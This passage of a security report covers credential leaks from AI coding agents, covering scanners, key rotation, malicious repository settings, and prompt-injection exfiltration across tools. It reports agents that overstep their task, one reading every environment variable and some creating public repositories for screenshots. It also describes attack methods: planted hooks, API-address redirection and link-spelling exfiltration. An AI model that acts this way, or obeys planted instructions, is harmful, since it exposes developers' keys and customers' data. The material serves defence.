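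The sample may contain more than 520 leaking skills. The detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and stopped tracking a key once the code copied it to another variable, and each sandbox run had a two-minute limit. The study counted every listed skill equally, whether or not anyone used it, so 3.1% isn't the chance that an installed skill leaks.

### Whether agents make commits leakier

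GitGuardian found keys in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of public GitHub commits in general. These figures describe the last step of a leak, when a key reaches a public commit.

These figures appear to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, although SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) describes them as the share of commits that contain a secret. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion commits, or about 1.5 per hundred. On this measure, one commit with ten keys counts as much as ten commits with one key each. If people using an agent make larger commits, that alone could raise their rate.

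Some of the gap may also reflect inexperience, if beginners are especially likely to use Claude Code. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

Some differences between the groups may exaggerate the gap, but the baseline may understate it. The 1.5% figure covers all public commits, including those made with Claude Code and other agents, so a comparison with purely human commits might show a larger difference. A person decides whether to accept and push the agent's code, so even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the agent and its user together.

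The gap between the two rates began to narrow around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to SC Media. Possible explanations include a better model and a change in who was using Claude Code. Either way, the yearly average is a poor guide to how agents behave in late 2026.

A figure from the skills study has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the cases with hardcoded keys, and suggest that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding keys. But they give no matching figure for skills without hardcoded keys. People who write skills for AI agents probably use AI for much of their code, so the share could be just as high among those skills.

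### An agent that read every variable

An agent looking for a missing setting can expose far more keys than its task requires. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security company NordLayer. During a routine code review, a coding agent could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

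Listing all the variables puts every key the developer has loaded into the context, whereas looking up one by name would have added only that value. The repetition is unsurprising because a new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so a developer's warning carries over only if someone saves it in an instruction file or the agent's memory.

The evidence for this case is thin because it is a vendor's account of a single incident. The vendor, NordLayer, also sells AI Scout, a product for monitoring how staff use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*). The agent's "confession" adds little, because a model asked to explain itself can produce a plausible story. A record of the commands it ran would be better evidence. Still, the behaviour requires nothing unusual, since any agent with a shell can list its environment.

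### Screenshots that agents published

Agents can also publish private information as images, which text searches miss. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub, in over 900 repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. The images showed customer billing records, unreleased features and a financial firm's withdrawal screen for a named client. The count covers internal images of all kinds, whether or not they show a credential.

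The leaks began when developers asked agents to change part of an interface and attach before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. GitHub lets people upload images to a pull request (a proposed change that others review) through the browser, but the agents worked from the command line, where they couldn't use that feature. Some of them put the images in a public repository instead, where anyone could see them.

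Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, using the Opus 5 model and a private test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent worked out that images stored in the private repository would not display in the pull request. It also understood that only the game's one file should go into that repository. "So I created a new public repo", it wrote. That met both conditions, and no attacker was involved. The test shows that an agent can do this unprompted, but not how often it happens.

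Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software company had saved the workaround as a skill to use on every development task, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Agents at several large organisations found the tool by themselves, but people can also run it, so a person may have decided to publish some of the 13,000 images.

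Companies had trouble noticing the leaks because 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Secret scanners would also have missed a key in a screenshot, since they only read text. Glow, which sells security software for laptops and other devices, advises companies to start by checking the personal accounts of people who commit to their private repositories, including people who have left. It also recommends checking releases, since images attached to a release don't appear in the repository's file list.

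Many of these leaks depended on an agent being allowed to publish without asking. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, quotes Glow's advice that most agents can be configured not to work unattended. If the agent had to ask for confirmation before creating a public repository, a developer who read the prompt could stop the leak.

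## How to scan for exposed keys and clean up

A developer can find exposed keys and deal with them in this order:

1. List the agent's files in every repository and in the home directory.
2. Scan the files as they are now.
3. Scan each repository's version history.
4. Check which files a package would publish.
5. Scan local transcripts and backups.
6. Rotate every key found, which means replacing it and cancelling the old one.
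7. Make git stop tracking the files that held keys.
8. Add those files to the repository's own `.gitignore`.
9. Set up checks that catch the next key at the commit or the push.

The scans come first because they show which keys to rotate. If step 2 turns up a key that is already public, the developer should revoke it right away, before finishing the other scans.

### Where to look

The list should cover Claude Code's settings, MCP and instruction files, in both projects and the home directory. Cornelißen adds other tools' folders, such as `.cursor/`, `.gemini/` and `.specstory/`, and the memory and handover notes that agents write for later sessions.

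Two git commands, adapted from Cornelißen's to cover subfolders, show whether a repository contains Claude Code's files or once did:

```bash
git ls-files '*.claude/*'
git log --all --oneline -- '*.claude/settings.local.json'
```

The first command lists tracked files in any `.claude` folder. The second lists every commit that changed the local settings file, including one that deleted it. Neither finds untracked files, so the developer also has to search the disk, including the home directory. Domus Docs' *CR-2026-02-26* (2026), a log of one emergency clean-up, describes approval rules in `~/.claude/settings.local.json` that contained a backup passphrase and a firewall's API key.

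Gitleaks is a free secret scanner. Its `gitleaks dir` command scans the current files in a folder, while `gitleaks git` scans the commit history and can find deleted keys (Reed, 2026, *OSS Spotlight*). Running `gitleaks dir` on `~/.claude` covers the transcripts and configuration backups. Reed also notes that the project is winding down new feature work, a consideration for teams choosing a scanner now.

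If the coding agent runs the scan, any key in the output enters the agent's context and a new transcript. A developer should run the scan in a separate terminal, or at least use the `--redact` option, which hides the keys in the output.

For npm packages, `npm pack --dry-run` lists the files that a release would contain. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the researchers who found settings files on npm recommend excluding the `.claude` folder in `.npmignore`, checking the contents even if `package.json` has a list of files to publish, and reviewing versions that are already out. However, npm uses `.gitignore` only when a folder has no `.npmignore`, so a developer who creates an `.npmignore` containing only `.claude` may publish `.env` in the next release. The new file has to repeat the relevant entries from `.gitignore`.

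### How secret scanners work

The simplest way to find exposed keys is to search for known formats, because many providers issue keys in a fixed format. An Amazon access key ID, for example, starts with one of a few four-character prefixes, such as `AKIA`, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A scanner stores this format as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. This method produces few false alarms when the format is distinctive, but it cannot find a password that its owner made up.

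Scanners can miss a key with a known format because of the characters around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a function call or a configuration file. One scanner with 43 rules detected at least 99.8% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Some of its rules required a word boundary after the key, meaning a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets another kind of character. There is no word boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so those rules missed keys that ended in a hyphen and were followed by a quotation mark.

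The version of Gitleaks that Mishra tested had a different defect. It recognized a key only if certain characters followed it, a problem that affected six of the nine credential types it could detect. TruffleHog, another widely used scanner, had neither problem but covered the fewest types. The comparison included only ten credential types and found no statistically significant differences in detection rates, so it doesn't support a ranking. Mishra also wrote the 43-rule scanner.

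Scanners look for keys in unknown formats by measuring how random a string looks, usually with Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the fraction of characters equal to $c$. The word `password` scores 2.75 bits per character, and a 32-character string with no repeated characters scores 5. A high score is weak evidence of a key, because file checksums and random identifiers also score high. Scanners also miss short passwords, because an eight-character string cannot score above 3 bits per character, however random it is, and a threshold that excludes ordinary words will exclude it too.

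The surrounding words can help identify such passwords. A variable named `db_password` suggests that the value beside it is a secret, even if the value is `sunflower`. Simple rules search for names like this, while newer scanners use a trained model to analyze the surrounding code. Both can wrongly flag a placeholder in an example, and both can miss a secret stored under an uninformative name.

Finally, a scanner can test a key by sending it to the service that issued it. TruffleHog does this by default, and its `--no-verification` option turns the check off. A successful check confirms that the key works, but a failed check doesn't prove that it is invalid, because the key may work only from the company's network or the service may have been down. Many kinds of credential have no automatic check.

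A live check also uses the credential, which can set off an alarm or leave a login record that confuses a later investigation. To check a database connection string, the scanner has to connect to the address in the file and may send the password there, which is unwise if somebody else now controls that address. Testing a stranger's key can amount to using their account without permission. A developer who finds their own key in a public file doesn't need the test, since they should rotate the key whatever the result.

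### What two scanners found in the same files

Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 public settings files in which it had found real secrets. IT Post gives the number of files that each tool flagged and the number that neither did. The last two rows follow from those figures:

| Result | Files | Share of 1,122 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Gitleaks flagged the file | 564 | 50.3% |
| TruffleHog flagged the file | 643 | 57.3% |
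| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19.2% |
| At least one flagged it | 907 | 80.8% |
| Both flagged it | 300 | 26.7% |

Both tools missed 215 of the 1,122 files, so at least one tool flagged the other 907. The tools' separate counts add up to 1,207 because files flagged by both are counted twice, so the overlap is 1,207 − 907 = 300 files.

The overlap is small enough to make a second scanner worthwhile. Gitleaks alone would have missed 558 files, and adding TruffleHog cuts that to 215. If the tools' misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 238 files, which is close to the actual 215.

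The true detection rates may be lower than these figures suggest. The 1,122 files are those in which Apiiro found secrets, so a secret that Apiiro also missed doesn't count against either tool. The figures also count files rather than secrets, so a tool that found one of three passwords in a file gets full credit. On the other hand, some of the secrets Apiiro labeled "real" may be harmless values that a scanner was right to skip.

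The comparison cannot show precision, the share of a scanner's alarms that are real. Measuring it would also require running both tools on files without secrets and checking their alarms by hand. Other tests suggest that false alarms are common. *IssueGuard* (2026) measured precision on GitHub issue reports at 55% for TruffleHog and 49% for Gitleaks, while both found at least 90% of the secrets. Its own detector, which uses a language model to read the context, reached 92% precision with similar coverage. In *Argus* (2025), TruffleHog produced 370 false alarms on ten popular repositories and Gitleaks produced 635. A developer can easily check the extra alarms from a second tool on a few settings files, but checking them for a company's entire version history could take weeks.

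### A rule for passwords in commands

The way approval rules store secrets may explain why scanners missed these files. When Claude Code saves a full command in a rule, the command may include a database password after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p`. Cornelißen explains that scanners look for a known prefix and a random string, but a password in one of these positions looks like an ordinary word.

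The position itself can serve as the pattern. This Gitleaks configuration keeps the built-in rules and adds one for the three cases:

```toml
[extend]
useDefault = true

[[rules]]
id = "password-in-saved-command"
description = "Password inside an approved shell command"
path = '''\.claude/settings(\.local)?\.json$'''
regex = '''(?:PGPASSWORD=|sshpass\s+-p\s*|mysql\s(?:[^"]*\s)?-p)(?:\\?["'])?([^\s"'\\$<]{4,})'''
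secretGroup = 1
```

The `path` line limits the rule to Claude Code's settings files. The regular expression finds one of the three openings, skips a quotation mark if there is one, and captures the next four or more characters. It ignores values that begin with `$` or `<`, so the rule doesn't flag `PGPASSWORD=$DB_PASSWORD` or `PGPASSWORD=<password>`. The rule has no entropy threshold because a threshold would make it miss `sunflower` again.

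Most false alarms will probably come from passwords of little value. A developer who approves `PGPASSWORD=postgres psql -h localhost` saves a real password, but one that only opens a test database on their own laptop. Placeholders such as `changeme` also match. Gitleaks can skip listed words, but a team that lists `postgres` will also miss that password when it protects a production database. Reading the extra alarms is safer than skipping the word while the rule covers only a few files. The rule would also match setup guides and test scripts if it were applied to a whole repository.

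The rule still misses passwords that start with `$`, are shorter than four characters, or are passed to other programs, such as `curl -u name:password`. The search in the Domus Docs log is broader and includes `_PASS=`, `_TOKEN=` and `API_KEY`, but it also matches commands that only mention a variable with such a name. A developer should test any new rule on made-up passwords, quoted and unquoted, before relying on it. Mishra's first repair of the hyphen problem looked plausible but broke two rules, and only rerunning the full test revealed this.

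### Why rotation comes before deletion

Deleting a key from a file removes one copy, but the key keeps working. Other copies may exist in the repository's history, forks, clones, published packages and transcripts. Rotating the key disables every copy, including those nobody has found. Deleting keys before rotating them also erases the developer's list of what to rotate, and strangers can use a public commit titled "remove password" to find the key.

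Many owners never rotate a leaked key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that nearly 70% of the secrets that were valid when the company found them in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026. These percentages exclude secrets that were already invalid in 2022 or that GitGuardian couldn't test.

Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, reports a larger test in *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). The company searched a copy of 224 million public repositories, collected up to August 2025, and tested the keys it found in July 2026. The 543,699 keys that still worked had been exposed for a median of 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The median is a poor estimate of how long a typical leaked key survives, because it excludes keys that owners had already cancelled and every key it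 includes had been public for at least about a year. The total is a minimum for public GitHub because the copy contained no version history.

According to GitHub's own figures, reported in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026), manual revocation takes about 40 days on average, and more than 90 days for one in five exposed secrets. The average presumably covers only secrets that someone revoked, which would explain why it is so short when most of GitGuardian's 2022 keys still worked four years later. Even 40 days gives a thief plenty of time to use a key. GitHub also reports some leaked keys to the services that issued them. Some of these services cancel the keys automatically, but Truffle Security notes that they don't have to.

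GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of outages, since cancelling a key can break every program that uses it. GitGuardian's *Rotating 1,000 Service Account Passwords With Zero Outages* (2026) describes how one team replaced more than 1,000 credentials across over 150 applications without an outage. The team first listed what depended on each credential and kept a way to revert. In the example setup, the developer would create a new database account, put its password everywhere the old one was used, check that everything works, and then disable the old account. If a key is already public, the time when both old and new credentials work should be as short as possible, and if that key is also powerful, a brief outage may do less harm than leaving it active. Afterwards, the developer should check the service's logs for unexplained use.

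With the old key dead, the developer can take the file out of git:

```bash
git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json
echo ".claude/settings.local.json" >> .gitignore
```

The first command leaves the file on the developer's disk but removes it from the next commit. The second adds it to the shared ignore list, which the developer should then commit. The developer should also delete the old password from the file's allow rules and any backups and transcripts. Rewriting the repository's history is optional at this point. It can remove private information that nobody can rotate, such as a customer's name, but it doesn't change other people's forks and clones.

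### Checks at commit and push

A pre-commit hook is a script that git runs before it records a commit. ironPeak recommends one that rejects any commit containing files from AI tools' folders. This would stop an approved password even if no scanner recognised it, but it would also block project settings and skills that a team wants to share. Rejecting only `settings.local.json` and scanning the rest avoids that problem. SonarSource's *Secrets scanning* describes hooks for commits and pushes. It also describes one that runs before a coding agent reads or writes a file, which can keep a recognised key out of the agent's context.

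Cloning a repository does not install its Git hooks, and anyone, including an agent, can skip a pre-commit hook with `--no-verify`, so a team also needs a check on the server. ironPeak suggests scanning in the build pipeline to catch secrets before they reach the remote repository, but a hosted pipeline normally starts after the push, when any key in a public repository is already exposed.

GitHub's push protection acts earlier, by blocking any push that contains a recognised secret unless the developer bypasses the block. It has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024. Truffle Security estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the keys it recognises reach public code. But 51.8% of the working keys in the company's test had formats that the default settings don't block, including 51,067 MongoDB connection strings and 33,343 Google API keys. GitHub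 classes connection strings and private keys as generic patterns, which an organisation has to turn on. Google API keys get through because the same format is used for paid access to the Gemini model and for map keys that are meant to appear in web pages.

GitHub reports that push protection blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets across all the types it can detect, and the rest are found after exposure. GitHub has trained a model that reads the surrounding code and can recognise passwords without a known format. The company says the model could more than double the number of secrets that push protection blocks. Developers have to wait for the check, and the model cut median scan time by 86%, according to Ozturkler and Fu (2026) in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*.

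GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced the push check in October as a private preview. It is for organisations that pay for GitHub's secret protection on a Team or Enterprise Cloud plan, and an administrator has to enable it. Once billing begins, each check can cost credits even if it blocks nothing. An individual developer with a free public repository therefore still relies on push checks that look for secrets in known formats.

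GitHub has also recently added two features that work after a push. *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (GitHub, 2026) describes a rule that stops a merge until a scan has finished and someone has resolved every alert about a secret that the pull request introduced. The rule covers only known provider formats unless an administrator adds more. In November 2026, GitHub also began scanning the logs of its build service, GitHub Actions, in a public preview (GitHub, 2026). The scan starts when a run ends and looks for provider formats, so it could find a GitHub token that an agent printed during a build but would probably miss a database password.

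## Repositories whose settings files can take a developer's keys

Files from other people's projects can also expose a developer's keys. Suppose the developer in the example setup clones a stranger's project to reproduce a bug, then starts the agent in its folder. The project may include its own agent settings, and some of these can start programs on the laptop or change where the agent sends its requests.

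A setting that takes effect before the developer answers Claude Code's question about trusting the folder is especially dangerous, because the developer has no chance to refuse it. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in how Claude Code handled project settings. Check Point calls the flaws critical, and Anthropic fixed all three before the report came out on 25 February 2026.

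| What the settings controlled | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Advisory published |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Commands that run on events (hooks) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025, as GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 |
| Approval of the project's MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025, as CVE-2025-59536 |
| The address for API requests | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026, as CVE-2026-21852 |

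### Hooks

A hook is a shell command that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as after each file edit or at the start of a session. Teams use hooks to format code or to block changes to production files. Claude Code runs them regardless of what the model does. Because a repository's `.claude/settings.json` can define hooks, anyone who can commit to the repository can add a command that runs on other people's machines.

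The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, which mentioned executing files "with your permission". Because Claude Code asked before running ordinary shell commands, they expected a second prompt about the hook itself, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the first.

The hook ran only after the developer agreed to trust the folder, but the prompt didn't mention that accepting would run a command. Anthropic fixed this with a clearer warning, so a hook still runs without further confirmation once the developer trusts the folder. It has the same access as the developer, as does anything else the agent starts.

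### MCP servers that the project defines

Starting a local MCP server means running a command, so a server entry in `.mcp.json` can launch any program. By the time Check Point tested this, Anthropic's new dialog warned about such commands. But Claude Code also had two settings that approved a project's servers in advance, so teams didn't have to approve each one by hand, and a repository could include those settings in its own `.claude/settings.json`. When the researchers did this, the server's command opened the calculator while the trust question was still on screen, unanswered.

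The design error was to let the repository supply both the command and the approval for it. Since the fix, servers can't run until the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings contain.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-12957. It read server definitions from `.amazonq/mcp.json` in the open project and started the servers without asking the developer. *MCP Auto-Execution*, from the security company Wiz, explains that each server inherited the developer's whole environment, which often includes cloud keys. In Wiz's test, a planted server could use the developer's active Amazon login. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

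Wiz reports that Amazon Q loaded a project's servers without a trust check, while AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the user must first trust the workspace when prompted. In both accounts, Amazon Q did not ask separately about the server, even if the developer had trusted the workspace for another reason, such as running its build tasks. Amazon Q now asks before it loads a project's servers.

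Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026. Amazon deployed the fix on 12 May, in version 1.65.0 of the language server that the editor plugins share, and published its bulletin on 23 June. The bulletin also covers CVE-2026-12958, in which the language server failed to check symbolic links (files that point to another location), so a link in a malicious project could lead outside the folder the developer had trusted. Version 1.69.0 fixes both flaws. Wiz tells users of version 1.65.0 or later that they don't need to do anything, but that applies only to the first flaw.

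### Where the agent sends its requests

Claude Code sends its API key with every request to the model. The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets the address for those requests, and a repository's settings file could change that address. Donenfeld and Vanunu routed the traffic through a program on their own machine and saw that Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full key, before they had answered whether they trusted the folder. A malicious repository could therefore have collected the key from anyone who started Claude Code in its folder, even if they then refused to trust it.

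This attack runs no code on the laptop, but the stolen key can expose other people's work. Anthropic lets teams group API keys into workspaces with shared file storage. The researchers found that a single key let them add and delete files in that storage and read files that colleagues had uploaded, despite a rule against downloading uploaded files. Whoever controls the new address can also change the model's replies, and the agent treats any tool calls in those replies as the model's own.

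Claude Code now sends no API requests until the developer accepts the trust prompt. If they accept without reading the settings, the redirection can still take effect.

All these flaws occur because a program acts on a project's files before the user has agreed to what the files do. This mistake is older than coding agents. Wiz lists related flaws in the VS Code editor as far back as 2020, and in the agents Cursor and Windsurf. Fixing individual cases has not ended the problem in Claude Code. CraftedSignal, a threat feed, describes another settings file that could bypass the trust question in versions before 2.1.53, because Claude Code loaded its configuration in the wrong order.

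### Who is responsible when nobody can answer

Scripts run Claude Code with the `-p` (`--print`) flag, which skips the trust question. In *The Repository That Steals Your API Key*, Santilli describes running version 2.1.7 this way in a folder whose settings changed the API address. A server at the new address received the test key.

Santilli reported this to Anthropic, which did not consider it a valid vulnerability. The company called it "a documented and purposeful behavior" and said users were responsible for running the mode only in trusted repositories. Santilli replied that automation is a primary use of the mode, and that a warning in the documentation doesn't stop a silent redirection, just as telling people "don't click links" doesn't stop phishing.

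Anthropic's argument is strongest for a job that builds or tests the project. Such a job runs the repository's code anyway, so a stranger who can change the settings file can usually steal keys through a test script too. The argument is weaker for a job that only asks the agent to summarise the code. Apart from the settings file, nothing in that job needs to run the stranger's code, so the file gives them access they would not otherwise have. A careful user could read the warning and still not realise that asking for a summary might send their key to someone else.

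The program doesn't have to assume trust when there is no person to ask. Anthropic's documentation makes an exception for `-p` with the `--worktree` option, which still requires that someone has already accepted the folder. Santilli also suggested letting only the user's own settings change the API address, or requiring a separate flag for project environment values. A company that sends its traffic through its own gateway could still set the address outside the repository.

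Google chose the stricter default for Gemini CLI after finding a similar problem there. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) records the April change and a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The score also covers a second flaw, in the rules for which tools may run. According to Google's advisory text, as reproduced by Miggo, the program now requires explicit trust before it processes a folder's configuration, even when it runs unattended. Pipelines that relied on the old behaviour lose their project settings until someone updates them.

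Google's change shows that a safer default is practical, although it breaks some existing jobs. Anthropic warned its users accurately, but Santilli has the better argument about the default. Until the default changes, anyone who uses `-p` has to decide whether to trust a repository before starting the program.

### The Miasma worm

Attackers used project settings in June 2026 to spread Miasma, a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect more repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* traces one burst of the attack on 3 June. Within 49 seconds, the same commit appeared in five repositories belonging to one developer, including `mantine-datatable`, which had 1,225 stars on GitHub. The commit message claimed to update dependencies. In fact, the commit added a large malicious script and changed the project so that five tools would run it:

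| Tool | What starts the script | What has to happen first |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session | The developer trusts the folder |
| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session | The developer trusts the folder |
| Cursor | A project rule telling the agent to run it as a setup step | The agent follows the instruction |
| VS Code | A task that runs when the folder opens | The developer trusts the folder |
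| npm | A replaced test command | Someone runs the tests |

The script searched for credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, and uploaded them to public repositories the attackers had created. If it found a GitHub token that could write to other repositories, it could infect those too. One of the upload repositories appeared 25 seconds before the first malicious commit, which fits this pattern. SafeDep suspects the attackers first got in with a stolen token but has not confirmed this.

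SafeDep found the planted hooks in 123 repositories. This is a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only indexed default branches. The count doesn't measure how many developers opened an infected project, or how many lost keys through an agent's settings rather than through the npm packages that the worm infected at the same time.

SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* explains that the attack relied on people accepting the trust question without reading it. The first SafeDep analysis is less precise, saying that opening the project runs the script "with no further interaction". Updating Claude Code would not have blocked the hook for someone who accepted the trust question. The question also doesn't appear when a developer pulls the malicious commit into a folder they already trust. Gemini CLI warns again if a hook's command changes, but SafeDep found that Claude Code did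 not.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June. SafeDep had found the planted files in two Microsoft projects, but HaystackID cautions that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories carried them. OpenSourceMalware reports that disabling one of the repositories broke other people's build pipelines, which relied on a component it held. It also says attackers had already published malicious versions of one affected project, `durabletask`, on 19 May. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, the attackers appear to have used the same credentials again in June, which would mean that a stolen credential still worked more than two weeks after the first attack.

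Deleting an infected project may not clean the laptop. Tenable found that the worm also searches the home directory for agents' settings files and adds a hook to them. Claude Code's user settings apply in every project, so a hook added there can run again in another project that has no malicious files.

If the worm has run, the developer should disconnect the laptop before revoking any leaked keys, then rotate them from a clean machine. Falcon Internet reports that the worm plants a decoy token and wipes the home directory if someone revokes that token while the machine is still connected. This is a single report from a minor source, but the precaution takes only a few minutes.

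The technique outlived the June attack. Pillar Security describes a later strain, Hades, which plants the same kinds of files.

### Plugins that change after review

A plugin bundles additions to an agent, such as skills, hooks and MCP servers, that a developer can install together. Red Hat (2026) notes that every part inherits the user's full permissions, although the user agreed only to the installation. Some marketplaces pin a plugin to the exact commit that someone reviewed, so its owner cannot replace the code later.

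AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how these pins failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from git but didn't check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account, could make git supply different code while the pin still looked correct. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent could install the replacement without any action by the user.

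AIR sells protection against malicious plugins, but some independent evidence supports its account. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found a public change in Codex 0.146.0 that verifies plugin commits. AIR says Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, though the release notes don't mention a fix. In late September, Digital Matters found no reported fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program for most users.

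### Before opening an unfamiliar repository

1. Update the agent and its editor plugins. The fixes above require at least Claude Code 2.1.179, Codex 0.146.0 and Amazon's language server 1.69.0.
2. Clone the repository from a terminal, without opening it in an editor or starting an agent. Cloning alone does not trigger the planted files that SafeDep describes.
3. List the files that can start programs or instruct an agent. The second command lists symbolic links:

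```bash
git ls-files | grep -E '(^|/)\.(claude|gemini|cursor|vscode|amazonq)/|(^|/)(\.mcp\.json|(CLAUDE|AGENTS|GEMINI)\.md|package\.json|composer\.json|Gemfile)$'
git ls-files -s | grep '^120000'
```

4. Read those files in a plain text viewer. Look for hooks, server commands, tasks that run when a folder opens, and any setting that changes an API address. Follow each command to the script it runs.
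5. Refuse the trust question if any command or address has no clear purpose. Don't use `-p` there either.
6. Check the same files again before merging new commits, because a folder that is already trusted may not prompt another question.
7. If the project has to run before anyone can review it, use a virtual machine or container that holds no real keys and cannot reach the home directory.

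## How tools that are safe alone become dangerous together

A setup can leak private data even if the developer trusts every repository and every tool in it. Suppose a stranger writes a request in issue 41 that asks for customer records. The agent in the example setup reads the issue with `issue_read`, gets the records with `db_query` and posts them with `issue_comment`. Each tool works as its programmers intended, but the attack needs all three.

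### Three roles and the lethal trifecta

This kind of theft needs tools in three roles. An untrusted-content tool can bring text written by outsiders into the context. A private-data tool can read data or credentials that outsiders should not have. An outbound tool can send data where outsiders can read it.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid having all three roles together. Companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by closing the outbound route, but when a user combines tools from several sources, no single vendor controls the result.

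Outbound tools are easy to overlook because some seem only to read data. To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to a server, and the server's owner can record it. If an attacker persuades the agent to put private data in the address, the request sends that data to the server's owner.

Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude chat app by letting the fetch tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul exploited the last of these permissions in 2026 with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out private details by following one link after another, which gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages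 it has fetched.

### Why a shared context connects the tools

In an ordinary program, a function that reads bug reports and a function that queries a database don't exchange data unless a programmer writes code to connect them. A coding agent needs no such code because every tool's output goes into the same context, and the model can use anything there to write the next tool call. It can copy a customer record into a comment, or use `web_fetch` to open an address from a bug report.

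The model also cannot reliably tell which text in its context it should obey. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), notes that the protocol does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds that MCP has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do for a particular task. The agent can therefore query the customer database while fixing an unrelated display bug.

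Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, concludes that defenders have to consider every possible combination of tools. Seven tools form 128 sets, counting the empty one, and each additional tool doubles the number. Invariant Labs calls a sequence of tool calls that would break security a "toxic flow", and a later section covers programs that search for these flows. Ordinary access reviews tend to miss them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains that reviewers confirm each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely ask whether an outsider's text could link the tools.

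### Damage without data theft

An attacker can do harm without getting any private data out of the company if the agent has one tool that reads untrusted content and another that changes or destroys things. In the example setup, `db_query` runs with an administrator's rights, so instructions planted in an issue could lead the agent to delete the company's orders.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes a broader rule from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

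- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

This rule allows an agent to read untrustworthy input and change things, as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. In an update to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison points out that this combination can still cause harm. For example, an agent that works only on a public project has no secrets to leak but could still add a security flaw to code that other people install.

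Some changes also give the attacker new powers. Suppose the developer removes the `shell` tool but keeps `write_file`. An attacker's instructions could still lead the agent to add a command to `.bashrc`, a file that many terminals run when they open. The command would then run the next time the developer opens a terminal. Zhao and colleagues did not measure this route and describe it as a subject for future work, but it needs no unusual conditions because the terminal is designed to run that file.

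Files that define hooks or MCP servers work the same way. Anyone who can write to such a file effectively has delayed shell access. The delay also weakens permission checks, because the agent asks the developer to approve the file edit, if it asks at all, and doesn't ask again when the command runs.

Restricting `write_file` to the project folder protects `.bashrc`, but an agent can still use the tool to get its own commands executed. The project's `package.json` sets the command that `npm test` runs, and the tests themselves are code. If the agent edits either, its changes run the next time the developer runs the tests.

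### Counting the paths in the example setup

The seven tools fill the three data-theft roles as follows:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Outbound |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| `read_file` | | Yes | |
| `write_file` | | | |
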